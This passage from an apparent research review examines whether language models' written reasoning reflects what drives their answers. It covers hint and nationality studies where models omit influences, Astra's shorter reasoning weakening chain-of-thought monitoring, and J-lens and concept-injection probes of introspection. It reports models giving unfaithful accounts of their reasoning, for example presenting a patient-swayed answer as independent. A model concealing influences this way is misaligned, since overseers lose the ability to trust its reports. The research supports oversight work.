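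Zaman and Srivastava argue that if models were truly unfaithful, more runs would not help. They also argue that the contrast between types of hint shows that the measure can distinguish incompleteness from unfaithfulness. But faithful@k can never fall as k increases, whatever the reason for the mentions. A model that mentions a hint in 13% of runs on every question will reach 89% at k = 16, while one that mentions it in 0.1% will reach only 1.6%. Different mention rates could therefore produce the same contrast. The repeated runs do show that Gemma could mention the professor, but this doesn't help a user who sees a single response.

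Their second argument is stronger. They measured the hint's natural indirect effect, as Pearl defines it, on the model's answer through its reasoning. They took reasoning that a model had written with a hint in the prompt, kept only reasoning that didn't mention the hint, and gave it to the model with the original, unhinted question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the effect on the hinted answer was significant in all three small models they tested. The hint had changed the reasoning, and the changed reasoning made the hinted answer more likely, so the reasoning was not merely a justification added after the model had settled on its answer. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3-32B, where reasoning written with a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

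The loan experiment gave a similar result. The researchers took cases where the reasoning didn't mention nationality and switched the applicant's nationality without changing the reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so most of nationality's influence had passed through the written reasons. But a reason can affect an answer and still mislead readers about how the decision was made. The model wrote that the $1,090 gap was minor, which probably helped get the Canadian's loan approved, but it wrote that only because he was Canadian. A reader would wrongly conclude that an American with the same finances would also get the loan.

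Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint does not by itself make an explanation false, and they do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful. Incompleteness could also explain many of the nine frontier models' omissions, at least where the reasons they gave were sound. It does not explain an argument that fish causes cancer, or two different release dates for one film. A lack of space also does not explain why, in Anthropic's experiment, the chains of thought that omitted hints were longer than those that mentioned them.

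Training a model to rely more on its reasoning only modestly increases how often it mentions the influences that changed its answers. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewarded Gemma-3-4B for correct answers that became less likely when they shuffled the lines of its reasoning. The model's reasoning then mentioned 34.0% of the hints that changed its answers, compared with 20.2% for the best of the other training methods they tried, but still left out about two thirds of them. Calling such explanations incomplete rather than unfaithful makes little difference to someone checking whether a bank's model considered nationality, because the cause is missing either way.

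## Does a model's answer depend on its written reasoning?

A chain of thought can leave out a cause and still help produce the answer. In the loan experiment, most of nationality's influence passed through written reasons that never named it as a factor. Conversely, a model could write a complete and correct argument after its activations had already determined the answer. The same internal state would then produce both the argument and the answer, so changing the argument would not change the answer.

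### Editing the text

The simplest tests of dependence edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues used edits of this kind in 2023:

- Cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once.
- Insert an error and let the model continue from there.
- Replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots.

If a model gives the same answer after its written reasoning is edited, it apparently didn't need what the edit removed. But different edits can give conflicting results. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested two edits on five small models and four yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On the anachronism task, however, reasoning with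 a misleading error changed more than half of every model's answers. The models could answer these questions without any reasoning, but they still followed bad reasoning when given it.

Researchers can remove a model's written reasoning to test whether the model needs it, or corrupt the reasoning to test whether the answer follows the altered text. If an inserted error doesn't change the answer, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may have processed the error and detected it. Most users would want it to do that, but the test would count this as evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning.

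*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) cites experiments in which replacing the chain of thought with meaningless filler kept much of its benefit on some tasks. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but fixed text such as a row of dots can't store an intermediate result. Filler therefore shouldn't be able to replace a real chain of thought when each step needs the result of the last and the steps don't all fit into one forward pass.

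*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Tutek and colleagues (2025) that makes a model unlearn the knowledge a reasoning step uses, then checks whether the answer changes. Because the method edits the model rather than the text, it avoids giving the model strange text to process. But unlearning a fact also removes it from any computation the model doesn't write down, so a changed answer shows that the answer depended on the fact but doesn't show that it depended on writing the fact down.

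### Answers settled before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues also looked for the answer inside the network before the model had written any reasoning. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and subtracted its average on questions the model went on to answer "no" from its average on those it answered "yes". They then scored new questions by how closely their activations pointed along this direction. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest of the five models:

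| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging claims about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The model's answer was hardest to predict in advance on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most. The model got about 12% of the anachronisms questions wrong, so a direction with an AUC of 0.999 apparently predicted its wrong answers as well as its correct ones.

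To test whether the direction affected the answer, the researchers steered the model along it at every token the model wrote. This changed more answers than steering along a random perpendicular direction of the same length. In one case, the model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi to be implausible, but when steered it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases, the steered model stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

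When the stated facts stay true and only the conclusion changes, the steering has probably changed the answer without acting through the text. The claim about basketball is more ambiguous, since the false fact could have led the model to the new answer. Cox and colleagues also kept steering while the model wrote its answer, so they may have pushed it directly towards one of the two options. They acknowledge that they would have to stop steering before the answer to rule this out. Their experiment therefore shows that steering along a direction available before the reasoning can change the answer, but not that the model had already chosen its answer at that point. They had little success steering a reasoning model, though probes could partly predict its answers.

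Larger reasoning models show a similar split between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weights GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU, a broad exam with many questions that only need recall, probes could read the final answer from the activations long before a monitor could identify it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the models did more genuine reasoning. The models backtracked or announced a realisation almost only in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the model's expected answer, so these remarks were not merely performative.

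The researchers then used the probes to decide when to stop the reasoning. This reduced the number of tokens by up to 80% on MMLU and up to 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Because stopping early is an intervention, it gives better evidence than the probes alone that much of the text after the stopping point was unnecessary. The text before that point may still have been essential.

### Tracing the effect through the text

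Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measured how much an answer depends on the activations at the positions of the reasoning text. One layer at a time, they replaced those activations with activations from a run without reasoning and recorded how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. As a control, they did the same at an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. Apart from safeguards against very small numbers, their score for each layer is

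CMI = max(0, D_text − D_control) / (D_text + D_control)

where D_text and D_control are the two falls. If, with invented numbers, D_text is 0.9 and D_control is 0.3, the score is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The researchers call 1 minus this score the bypass.

Most scores were low on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps to answer. The highest average over layers was 0.123, for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct, while Qwen3-4B scored 0. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082, compared with 0.0065 for phi-4, which is almost four times as large but has no special training in reasoning.

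Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a low score does not necessarily mean that the model bypassed its written reasoning. The model may have processed the text in an early layer and copied the relevant information to other positions. Replacing the activations at the text in a later layer would then have no effect. Averaging over layers can also hide a strong effect in one of them. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because the published results for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

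A more precise test is to change one step and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave models chains of two to six lookups among made-up words. To take an invented example, suppose a model is told that the blick of Dov is Marn, the tull of Marn is Sep, and the tull of Fenn is Rusk, and is asked for the tull of the blick of Dov. It writes "Marn" as its first step and answers "Sep". The researchers take the activations at that step from another run, in which the blick of Dov is Fenn, and patch them in where the model wrote "Marn". If the answer depends on that step, it should change to "Rusk". A patch that only disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce that word.

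In Qwen3-4B, patching layer 8 changed the answer to the predicted word 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers patched the same activations into random positions. Given this result, the model's CMI of 0 on StrategyQA can't describe how it uses reasoning in general. The lookups use facts that are new to the model and require it to write down each step, whereas it may be able to answer many StrategyQA questions without writing anything.

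Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the word in the text, which changed the answer as predicted 88.2% of the time. They conclude that text editing overstates how much the steps matter, but patching may instead understate it. Patching one layer leaves the original word in the text and in the earlier layers, where later tokens can still attend to it, while editing the text changes every layer. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt, which the model had to use, changed only 83% of answers.

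### Concepts shared with the direct answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues ask whether the concepts active when a model reasons are the ones it uses to answer directly. They ran five open-weights models on maths, logic and science questions, once without reasoning and once with the model's own reasoning in the context. With a sparse autoencoder, they listed the features active at the answer position in both runs. They then removed these shared features from the run without reasoning and measured the fall in the probability of the answer:

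Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after removal).

Removing the shared features had a large effect, while removing the same number of features active in only one of the runs had almost none. A control matched for the size of the edit gave the same result. However, the amount of overlap between the two runs poorly predicted the size of the effect. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

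Wang and colleagues interpret a large Δp as evidence that the chain of thought is faithful. However, the run they edited contained no chain of thought. If the same concepts separately produced the reasoning and the answer, Δp would be large even if the written reasoning had no effect on the answer. The effect was similar when they removed the features from the run with reasoning, but they again edited the answer position rather than the text. They also kept only questions on which the two runs gave the same answer, where the model is least likely to have needed its reasoning.

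The method may be more useful for finding causes that the reasoning leaves out. In the case studies, some of the shared features had labels that matched nothing in the written text. But the researchers removed features in groups, so their results don't show that any particular unmentioned feature mattered.

### Why long tasks should need the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak et al., 2025) argues that limits in the transformer architecture force models to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks. Suppose a calculation has 1,000 steps, each depending on the last, and one forward pass can do at most 50 of them. The model then needs at least 20 passes, and must use its text to carry an intermediate result from one pass to the next at least 19 times. If the calculation had only 40 steps, the model could do it in a single pass, and its written reasoning would not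 have to reflect the calculation.

Dependence on the text should therefore rise with the number of steps that build on one another. A question can be hard without needing any steps, for example if it asks about an obscure fact. Several results fit the prediction. Answers to logical deduction problems were the hardest to predict before the reasoning, and the models in *Reasoning Theater* settled on answers later when the questions needed several steps. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues found that their score tended to be higher on school maths problems that took more computation.

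The made-up lookups seem to be an exception. For Qwen3-4B, the share of patches that changed the answer as predicted stayed between 75% and 79% with two to six lookups. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% to 29.7%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that a weaker model's steps become mere narration as problems get harder. But a patch counts as successful only if the model completes the remaining lookups correctly, and Qwen3-1.7B answered only 120 of the 250 original problems correctly and in the right format. With six lookups, even editing the text produced the predicted answer less than half the time. Much of the decline may therefore come from later mistakes rather than from the model ignoring the patched step.

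The argument also applies only to causes that take a lot of computation. A professor's opinion or an applicant's nationality can influence an answer within a single pass, even if the rest of the problem takes many steps. A model could therefore depend heavily on its written reasoning and still leave out an influence that changed its answer.

This helps with the dispute between Barez and colleagues and critics such as Zaman and Srivastava. The critics found that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. That finding and the lookup experiment are both evidence that the answer depends on the written reasoning. Neither shows that the reasoning mentions every cause of the answer, which Barez and colleagues also require. So the critics are right that reasoning can affect the answer even when it omits a cause, but a reader still can't rely on it to list all the causes,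 as Barez and colleagues say.

### Is reasoning mainly in the activations?

Wang's position paper goes further and argues that researchers should treat a model's changing activations, rather than its text, as the reasoning itself. It compares this position with two rivals: the view that models benefit mainly from the content of the written steps, and the view that they benefit mainly from more computation, whatever form it takes.

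Wang's evidence that reasoning happens in the activations includes probes that can read an answer before the text reveals it, and experiments in which steering a few internal features improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Wang treats results from probes alone as weak evidence, and concedes that many studies can't distinguish between the three views because they change the text, the activations and the amount of computation together. Wang therefore defends reasoning in activations as a default assumption, not a rule for every task. The answer clearly depends on the written steps when, for example, a separate program executes them to produce it.

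The contrast between text and activations is partly artificial, however. Text can affect later passes only through activations, and on a long task the activations of one pass can feed into another full pass only through the text. A strong effect from editing activations is therefore not evidence that the text doesn't matter. Wang says that a convincing case that the text matters would need experiments that change the content of a written step without changing the amount of computation. The edits to the made-up words nearly meet this requirement, since swapping one word for another barely changes the length of the reasoning. The answer usually followed the new word, so the content of the text clearly mattered, at least for that task.

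### Reasoning that never becomes text

Some experimental models carry out intermediate steps without turning them into words. A design called Coconut feeds the network's final activation back in as its next input without first reducing it to a single token, so intermediate results don't have to pass through the text.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested the silent steps of Coconut and a related design, CODI, by setting one of six steps to zero. In several models, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers to school maths problems, but on common-sense questions it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Some of these changes may be due to disruption, because zero is an unnatural value. In models that reasoned in text, each step mainly affected the next, but in Coconut and CODI the influence often skipped several steps. Even a perfect translation of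 each silent step might therefore not show how the model got from one to the next.

Recurrent depth is a less drastic change. A model with this design, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* explains that the loops pass no additional state from one token to the next, and that a 32-layer model that runs its layers twice is as deep as an ordinary 64-layer model. Extra depth still reduces how much of the reasoning has to appear in the text. If the network in the earlier example could do 100 steps per pass instead of 50, it could finish the 1,000-step calculation in 10 passes and would have to write down only 9 intermediate results instead of 19.

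In September 2026, just before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique would make less of the model's thinking visible. Fortune (2026) identified the technique as recurrent depth and reported that OpenAI had used it in part of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused but, according to Gizmodo, did not deny that Astra used recurrent depth. He said the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

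OpenAI's tests show that Astra needs written reasoning less than earlier models did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning in text, it could do a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra would solve half of the competition maths problems that take people 30.9 minutes, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol would solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute notes that Astra's figure may be too high if the problems appeared in its training data.

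When it is free to reason, Astra also writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. This accounts for most of the decline in what a monitor can learn from them. When Astra did write at length, the difference mostly disappeared. One exception was a set of health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning Astra presented them as its own independent conclusions. As with the hints, the model did not always mention a simple influence, even in a long chain of thought.

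It is unclear how much of this change comes from recurrent depth. The system card's discussion of monitoring does not mention the technique. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes models' growing ability to work without written reasoning to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. He lists this ability as one reason OpenAI can rely less and less on reading chains of thought.

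Pachocki's limit on depth is only partly reassuring, because small increases in depth may have a large effect. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate from open-weights models that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of problem a model can solve without written reasoning. At that rate, going from 3.6-minute to 30.9-minute problems would take only about 2.3 times as many layers. According to the essay, the estimate is uncertain, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

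The essay also quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that OpenAI could easily increase the number of loops later. Huginn, a small academic model, provides some precedent, since its developers trained it with an average of 32 loops and then ran it with 64. If Astra can also run with different numbers of loops, OpenAI could give it the same problems at each setting, without written reasoning, and measure how much its performance depends on the number of loops.

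## Which internal states can a model report?

When a model solves part of a problem without writing anything down, a user can still ask it what it did. The answer is useful only if the model's internal state affects it. Conversation alone can't show whether it does, because models are trained on so much text about minds and neural networks that they can describe their own workings plausibly from general knowledge. Researchers therefore put something into the model that it could not have guessed, and then ask about it.

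### Planting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can detect concepts injected into their activations. He found a direction in activation space that represents a concept such as oceans, added it to the model's activations, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The prompt never mentioned the concept. *Introspection or entropy?*, which re-examines the method on open models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 said yes and named the right concept on only about 20% of trials, even with the injection at the best layer and strength. Blind guesses would almost never be right, so luck does not explain these successes.

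A model might name an injected concept without noticing anything, either by luck or because adding a direction for "ocean" also pushes it towards saying "ocean". That push doesn't so easily explain why the model says "yes" when asked whether a thought is present, since the question has nothing to do with oceans. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that models detected injections at moderate rates and never claimed to detect one that wasn't there. This rules out a model that always says yes, but not one that becomes more likely to say yes whenever something disturbs its activations, perhaps because the disturbance makes it less certain about everything. One way to check is to inject the same concept and ask an unrelated question whose answer is clearly no.

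Noticing an injection and identifying it also seem to be separate abilities. In experiments, large open-weights models could often detect that something was odd but not say what it was, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A model that reports an injected thought about apples may therefore have correctly detected an injection but confabulated its content.

Training affects how well models detect injected concepts. Macar and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models answered as the assistant character they learn to play after pretraining. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small, 7-billion-parameter model trained to report injected concepts. The model then correctly named "volcano", which was not among the concepts it was trained to report. It had therefore not just memorised a list of answers, though the injected direction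 could still have made the word more likely.

### Weights and rules learned in training

Plunkett and colleagues (2025) used training to create the state they asked about. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, for example between flats or between loans, using randomly chosen weights for the attributes of each option. This resembles the test that Morris and colleagues gave people choosing homes, except that Plunkett and colleagues set the weights themselves. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models reported the weights with some accuracy. Further training on such reports made the models' reports more accurate, including about other kinds of choice.

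A model can't infer from general knowledge that its choices depend more on ceiling height than on natural light. The weights on these features were random, so an accurate report must depend on them in some way. But the model may have learned the weights as facts about itself, or inferred them from what it would choose in hypothetical cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the report draws on the same computation that makes each choice.

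Models do much worse when they have to report a procedure. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, two fairly small open-weights models, to do four tasks without any written reasoning:

- sort lists of numbers
- combine values from a table
- solve chess puzzles
- play an invented game on a four-by-four board, where a piece can capture only when it moves from certain squares

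Both models improved at all four tasks. Their explanations of chess and the invented game did not improve along with their play, and often included false, made-up rules. The researchers also trained both models on the invented game while letting them reason in writing. Neither learned to state the rules correctly, and GPT-OSS 20B kept responding that it didn't know the rules.

The table task shows how easily a guess can be mistaken for introspection. The model had to look up two symbols in one table, combine their numbers and look up the result in a second table, but the instructions didn't say how to combine the numbers. In an early version the rule was to add them, and trained models often stated this correctly. But the models had guessed "add" about as often before any training, so the researchers changed the rule to subtracting the smaller number from the larger.

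These failures may not extend to larger models or more varied training. The models had learned each task in a very narrow form, and long training on chess had damaged their ability to write anything about chess. A weight may also be easier to report than a sequence of operations, because it belongs to one named attribute. The two experiments can't confirm this because they used different models and tasks.

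### The Jacobian lens

Planted states show that some reports depend on a model's internals, but they don't show which of its ordinary states a model can report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for these reportable states. They reasoned that such a state should make the model more likely to say a corresponding word, now or later. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find states that do this.

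For each layer ℓ, they calculate

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative, a Jacobian matrix, describes how a small change in h_ℓ,t would change h_final,t′. E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text.

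The averaging matters because an activation can have different effects in different texts. An activation for "spider" might make the model say "8" when someone asks about legs and "web" when someone asks about homes. Averaging over many texts should leave a general disposition to say "spider".

To read an activation, the researchers apply this matrix and then the model's usual last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

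This is the formula for predicting the next token, with J_ℓ h_ℓ in place of the final residual stream. The researchers read the highest-scoring words. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ, so it assumes that every layer represents words the same way the final layer does.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 copied out a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to work out 3² − 2 in its head. It wrote none of the arithmetic down, but halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens listed "nine" at one group of layers, "seven" at later ones, and the rest of "crookedly" in the last few.

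Each token has its own J-lens vector, the row for that token in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, so a combination of enough vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space holds only a few unrelated ideas at once. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the readout at any one time.

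The J-lens is built from causal effects, but those effects are averages over other texts. If "spider" appears in a readout, such an activation usually disposes the model to say "spider", but it may not be doing anything on this particular prompt. To find out, the researchers swap one concept for another. For a source word s and a target word t, with J-lens vectors v_s and v_t, they calculate

V = [v_s v_t]

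c = V⁺h

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of the two vectors that together best account for the activation h. These two amounts make up c, and σ swaps them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h contains 4 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby". The swap subtracts 3 units of the "soccer" vector and adds 3 of the "rugby" vector. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

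### How the J-space affects reports

Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changed which sport Claude said it had been thinking of, but another representation of rugby might have worked just as well. Gurnee and colleagues tested this using concept vectors found without the J-lens. For each concept, they took the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

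The researchers repeated the experiment in which Claude thinks of something and then names it, this time swapping one part of the vector at a time. Swapping the J-space part moved the target into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for pure J-lens vectors. The researchers scaled all the edits to the same size, so edit size does not explain the differences. When they held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to zero, so even its small influence on the report had passed through the J-space.

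Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the vectors. The J-lens vector for "rugby" is by definition a direction that tends to make the model say "rugby", which is also what the experiment measures. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the remainder, which contains over 90% of the variance, would have almost no effect.

Gurnee and colleagues also ran a version of the injection test. They told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought, and started its reply with a claim to have detected one. Without an injection, the most likely next word was "elephant", which the J-lens had already listed while Claude was reading the question. When they injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" into the question, Claude named lightning instead. It named the injected concept in most trials. Claude didn't say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the injection wasn't just forcing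 the word out wherever it could. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the test mainly measures whether Claude can identify a thought, not whether it notices one.

They also found attention heads that are especially good at copying J-space content between positions in the text. Switching off the top 1% of these heads lowered the rate at which Claude reported the injected concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not lower it. The heads therefore probably mediate between the injected state and the report.

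The J-space also affects answers that don't name its contents. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude says 8. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" in the J-space, it said 6. Similar swaps gave the predicted answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and on 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In another test, they used probes for the unspoken step, split each probe's direction into a J-space part and a remainder, and swapped each separately. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainder did so on 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they held the J-space amounts fixed. These swaps are stronger evidence than the naming experiment, because a direction that makes the model say "ant" has no built-in tendency to make it say "6".

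Much of the model's work doesn't need the J-space, however. Anthropic reports that when researchers removed the strongest J-space contents throughout the text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step questions dropped to near zero. The removal harmed its school maths much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the text then stored the intermediate results.

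A model could put a state in its J-space into words, but it may not. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began the model's answer with the option it had earlier rejected. Immediately afterwards, "BUT" was prominent in the J-lens readout, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. This finding comes only from reading the activations, so the "BUT" may have had no effect on what the model wrote.

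### One fact, two routes

The experiment in which researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" is the clearest evidence that a model can use information in one way and report it in another. The passage never named its language, and the researchers made the swap in the J-space while Claude processed the question. They tried more tasks than the three mentioned earlier:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
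|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

For the question about a change of language, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. Claude still detected it, even though its J-space now represented the surrounding Spanish as French too. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first four kinds of question on essentially every trial and barely affected the last two tasks.

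The swap shows that the continuation didn't need "Spanish" in the J-space. This is a fork, in which the language of the passage affects the report through the J-space and the continuation by another route. A researcher who only read the activations could easily have concluded that "Spanish" guided the continuation too, because it appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all the tasks.

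The J-space might still have contributed to the Spanish continuation, since removing one of two sufficient causes leaves the outcome unchanged. The original Spanish text also remained in the context, where later tokens could attend to it. A researcher could test whether the J-space was a backup by disrupting the other route and checking whether the swap then affected the continuation.

A second experiment used information that normally stays out of the J-space. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track the length of each line to know where to break it. Gurnee and colleagues gave it such passages with three tasks. In one example, when the task was only to continue the text, Claude broke the line at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty positions and Claude answered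 "46". When they asked for only the first letter of that number, numbers appeared at even more positions and Claude answered "F".

The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. Claude now gave the length as "65" and the first letter as "S", but its line breaks stayed where they were. The researchers found the same pattern across eleven passages. The unchanged line breaks are unsurprising, because there was little in the J-space to swap during that task. It is more informative that Claude broke the lines correctly without the count appearing there. The J-lens can evidently detect such counts, since they appeared as soon as Claude was asked a question that required them.

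The same can happen with grammar. Claude completed a sentence with an adjective without "adjective" appearing in the readout. When Claude was asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the readout while it was reading the same sentence.

Information can therefore drive a model's behaviour through a route that its report does not use. In the Spanish experiment, the report was wrong while the behaviour stayed right. In the line-length experiment, Claude's unedited report was correct, but the count it gave entered the J-space because of the question and wasn't there when Claude broke the lines. So an accurate answer to "how long are the lines?" is not evidence that Claude can observe how it decides where to break them. Researchers who inspect the model only while it explains itself may find a state that the question created.

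In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache compare this with human introspection, which they consider genuine but largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. They suggest that the J-space has a similar limitation and cite Haiku's false account of how it adds numbers as a possible example, but they say the evidence is still insufficient. Gurnee and colleagues did not run the swap on the addition problem, so it is not known whether Haiku's two routes to 95 lie outside the J-space.

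### Reviews and replications

Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that inspired the J-space research. According to this theory, information becomes available for report and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems through a global workspace. Gurnee and colleagues think the J-space plays a similar role in models, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

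One test inspired by the commentary compared Claude's ability to name a concept with its ability to use that concept to control its answer. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was then told to name either the implied country or a different one. When the researchers removed "France" from an early part of the J-space, Claude could still name it, but when told to name a different country, it said "France" about five times as often as it did without the removal. Removing "France" from later layers made Claude less likely to say it under either instruction. A concept in the J-space can therefore have different effects at different layers, and a readout from one layer may not show whether the model can report it.

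In Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long call the evidence for a special set of accessible representations strong, but warn that the J-space only approximates this set. They also point out that J-lens vectors may influence so much of the network partly because the method selects directions with large effects. If so, the accessible states might have little else in common, and different groups of them might become accessible through separate mechanisms.

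The J-space is only an approximation, partly because each J-lens vector stands for a single token. "Prompt injection" can only appear as two separate words, and a concept with no short name may not appear at all. The readout also doesn't show how concepts fit together, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear with no indication of which belongs to which. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The model may still be able to report a concept that the lens misses.

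Swaps can fail for the same reason. In one set of 192 trials, the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals or number words. The model's answers changed to match the swap in only 76 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that doesn't match the vectors for the number words.

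Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't yet predict whether a given computation will use the J-space. They describe tasks that don't need it as "automatic", but suggest that not needing the J-space could define "automatic", which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. He is persuaded that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens can partly read it. He expects the lens to be more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them, because it will miss some concepts and produce false positives. He also thinks its errors matter more when researchers edit activations than when they only read them, since removing a J-lens vector may remove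 only part of a concept.

Nanda and two colleagues tried to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The translation experiments worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda says his team could have made mistakes, or the weaker model could be the cause. In two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the unspoken step. Swapping one country for another might therefore work only because the vector for a country partly contains its capital. This explanation is less likely in Claude, because swapping the unspoken step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer.

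Nanda does not list the Spanish or line-length experiments among those his team replicated. The evidence for two separate routes therefore comes from eight passages in one experiment and eleven in the other, all with Anthropic's models. The effects were large and consistent, so they are unlikely to be a fluke, but other models might use the two routes differently.

The J-lens also did poorly in an independent test on GPT-2. It was worse than the simpler logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 tested layers of GPT-2 Small and in 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 Medium. Recovering the next token is an unfair test of a method meant to reveal intermediate steps, which often differ from that token. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, which is closer to its purpose. More data and different settings did not reverse the result. Both models are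 tiny and old, and the test included no swaps, so the results are weak evidence about how Claude's reports work. They do suggest that researchers should check the lens on each new model before relying on it.

### Looking for unfaithful reasoning

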